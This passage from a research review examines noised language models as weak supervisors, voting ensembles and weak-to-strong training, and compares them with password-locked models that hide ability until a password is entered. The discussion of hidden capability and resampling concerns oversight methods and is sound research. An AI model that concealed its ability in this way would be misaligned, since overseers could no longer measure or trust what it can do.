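where γ is the lead of the most common answer over the next one. For example, suppose that 40% of noised models choose the correct option on every question of a four-option test, and 20% choose each of the others. Each model scores about 40%, but a vote among 200 of them will be right at least 94% of the time. On problems with written numerical answers, the correct answer can win with even less support, because wrong answers tend to scatter. An answer that appears in 10% of draws wins if no wrong answer appears in more than 2%.

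A failed vote doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone, since noise can push most draws towards the same wrong answer. Dufour and colleagues give an example with two tokens, A and B, where the correct answer is AB. The model scores A slightly higher at the first step and B slightly higher at the second. With fresh noise at each step, AB is the most common answer, at 36%. If each draw adds the same random bias at both steps, a strong bias towards A produces AA and a strong bias towards B produces BB. These wrong answers each appear in 40% of draws and AB in only 20%, so the vote fails even though the original model gets both steps right. Weight noise that stays fixed throughout an answer could have a similar effect when the same choice comes up repeatedly.

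A successful vote can also mislead, because voting improves models without noise too. On Countdown, the original OLMo-3-7B scored 66.6% with one answer and 92.1% with a vote over 50 random samples. An ensemble of 50 selected noised versions scored 91.7%. The experimenter should compare the noised models' vote with a vote among samples from the original model. If the noised models' vote only matches the original's single-answer score, the noise may still have reduced capability.

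Genuinely small models also gain from voting. Dufour and colleagues report these scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on grade-school mathematics, with no noise added.

| Parameters | One answer | Vote over 50 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 79.2% |
| 3 billion | 81.0% | 88.5% |

Each of the two smaller models scored lower with 50 votes than the next size up did with one answer. This suggests comparing the models' scores after voting in a resampling test. If a noised 3-billion-parameter model and a genuine 1.5-billion one both score 60% on single answers, but voting raises the noised model to 88% and the small one only to 79%, the noised model has kept knowledge that the small one doesn't have.

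Published ensembles of noised models do not yet provide this test with noise strong enough to cause serious damage. The best evidence comes from Jerge and Evans, whose Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with strong noise in its reasoning and a five-way vote than with no noise and a single answer. They redrew the noise for each attempt, so their result is only weak evidence about fixed weights. Dufour and colleagues used weight noise with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, which barely weakened their model. On one set of Countdown puzzles, unselected draws scored 69.4% and the original scored 67.7%. Gan and Isola describe an earlier method, PEP, that also averages the predictions of noised models without selecting the best, but it tunes the noise to improve predictions.

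Results from weak noise may not extend to strong noise. At σ = 0.001, Dufour and colleagues could predict 89.7% of the changes in OLMo-3-7B's preferred tokens by treating the noise as a simple shift in its logits, but at σ = 0.006 they could predict only 25.3%. Strong noise evidently changes the computation in more complicated ways, and those changes may not cancel in a vote. A σ that degrades one model can also be too weak to degrade another. In Gan and Isola's tests at σ = 0.005, every draw of noise lowered the mathematics score of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but 64% of draws left the 32-billion-parameter version's score the same or higher.

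### Noised models as judges and sources of labels

No published experiment appears to have used a randomly noised language model as a debate judge, a critic or a deliberately weak source of labels, although one could easily be in an appendix or under another name. The closest case is the training run described earlier, in which Gan and Isola trained one model on the answers of 50 noised ones. The noised models generated 25,000 answers to 500 mathematics problems, and Gan and Isola kept only the harder problems for training. They also tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model, which improved from 79.8% to 84.3%. A vote among its 50 noised versions scored 87.1%.

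Gan and Isola picked noised models that did well, so their experiment doesn't show how a student learns from damaged ones. It does suggest that training a student on the answers of many noised models can have much the same effect as taking a vote among them. If that also holds for damaged models, a student trained on their combined answers could recover much of the ability the noise had hidden. This would undermine the earlier idea of using such training to produce one uniformly weaker model.

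The relationship between the student and the supervisor may also matter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that starts at 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. It explores the explanation that the two models know different things, and tests whether their similarity predicts the student's improvement, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that a supervisor's value depends on both its accuracy and how well it complements the student.

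Labels from a noised copy of the student would give the student very little new information, since nearly everything the copy has learned comes from the same training. A small model from another family might provide some information that the student lacks. Replacing that small model with a noised copy would therefore change both the kind of error in the labels and the amount of new information they contain.

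### Compared with other weak models

The main ways to obtain a weak model differ in the source of its errors as well as in convenience.

| Method | Source of the errors | Cost | Control over ability | Way to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Interference with knowledge that the model largely retains | No training, but calibration for each model and task | Continuous in principle, though the score falls steeply | Remove the noise |
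| Smaller model | Limited capacity and knowledge | Little, if a suitable model exists | Only the available sizes | None; use a larger model |
| Earlier checkpoint | Incomplete training | Little, if the developer has published it | Only the saved checkpoints | Use the final checkpoint |
| Password-locked model | Imitation of a weaker model | A training run and a weaker model's answers | Depends on the model it imitates | Enter the password |

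A smaller model is usually the most natural choice of supervisor for weak-to-strong training, because its errors come from real limits on what it can do. It may still be a poor stand-in for a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that people may make different kinds of errors when they supervise superhuman systems, and that future models may be much better at imitating people than present models are at imitating smaller ones.

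An earlier checkpoint shares its architecture and most of its training history with the final model, and its weakness is genuine because it hasn't yet learned what the final model knows. But a checkpoint from pretraining may not follow instructions, so the experimenter might have to fine-tune it before it can judge or label anything.

Password-locking can reproduce a weaker model's mistakes more faithfully than noise can, because it trains on that model's answers. If someone only needs weak labels, using the weaker model itself would be simpler. A password-locked model may be more likely than a noised one to stay weak under resampling, since random activation noise rarely restored the hidden mathematical ability in the tests described earlier.

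Noise has practical advantages that the other methods lack. The experimenter can remove it at any time to see how the supervisor would have answered at full strength. Because the weak and strong versions are otherwise the same model, their answers can be compared question by question and the differences attributed to the noise. The experimenter can also make any number of different weak versions from one model to check whether a result depends on one particular supervisor.

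The main argument against noise is that it disrupts a model's use of its knowledge, while the supervisors that researchers want to imitate lack that knowledge. Yang and colleagues used noised models to study people who had lost language through brain damage, and noised models probably resemble those people more closely than they resemble the supervisors. A concussed mathematician and a student who has never taken the course might get the same exam mark, but the mathematician would still recognise a sound proof more often.

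Success with a noised supervisor is hard to interpret, because the student may have averaged out the noise. Failure could be more informative. If a student can't learn the right rule from a supervisor whose mistakes are partly random, it will probably also struggle with equally frequent mistakes that follow a pattern it can easily learn.

A direct test would extend Burns and colleagues' comparison between labels from a real small supervisor and equally accurate labels made by random flips. The experimenter could add two sets of labels with the same accuracy, one from a model with a single fixed noise draw and one from a model with fresh noise. The share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats would show whether noised labels behave more like those of a small model or more like random flips.
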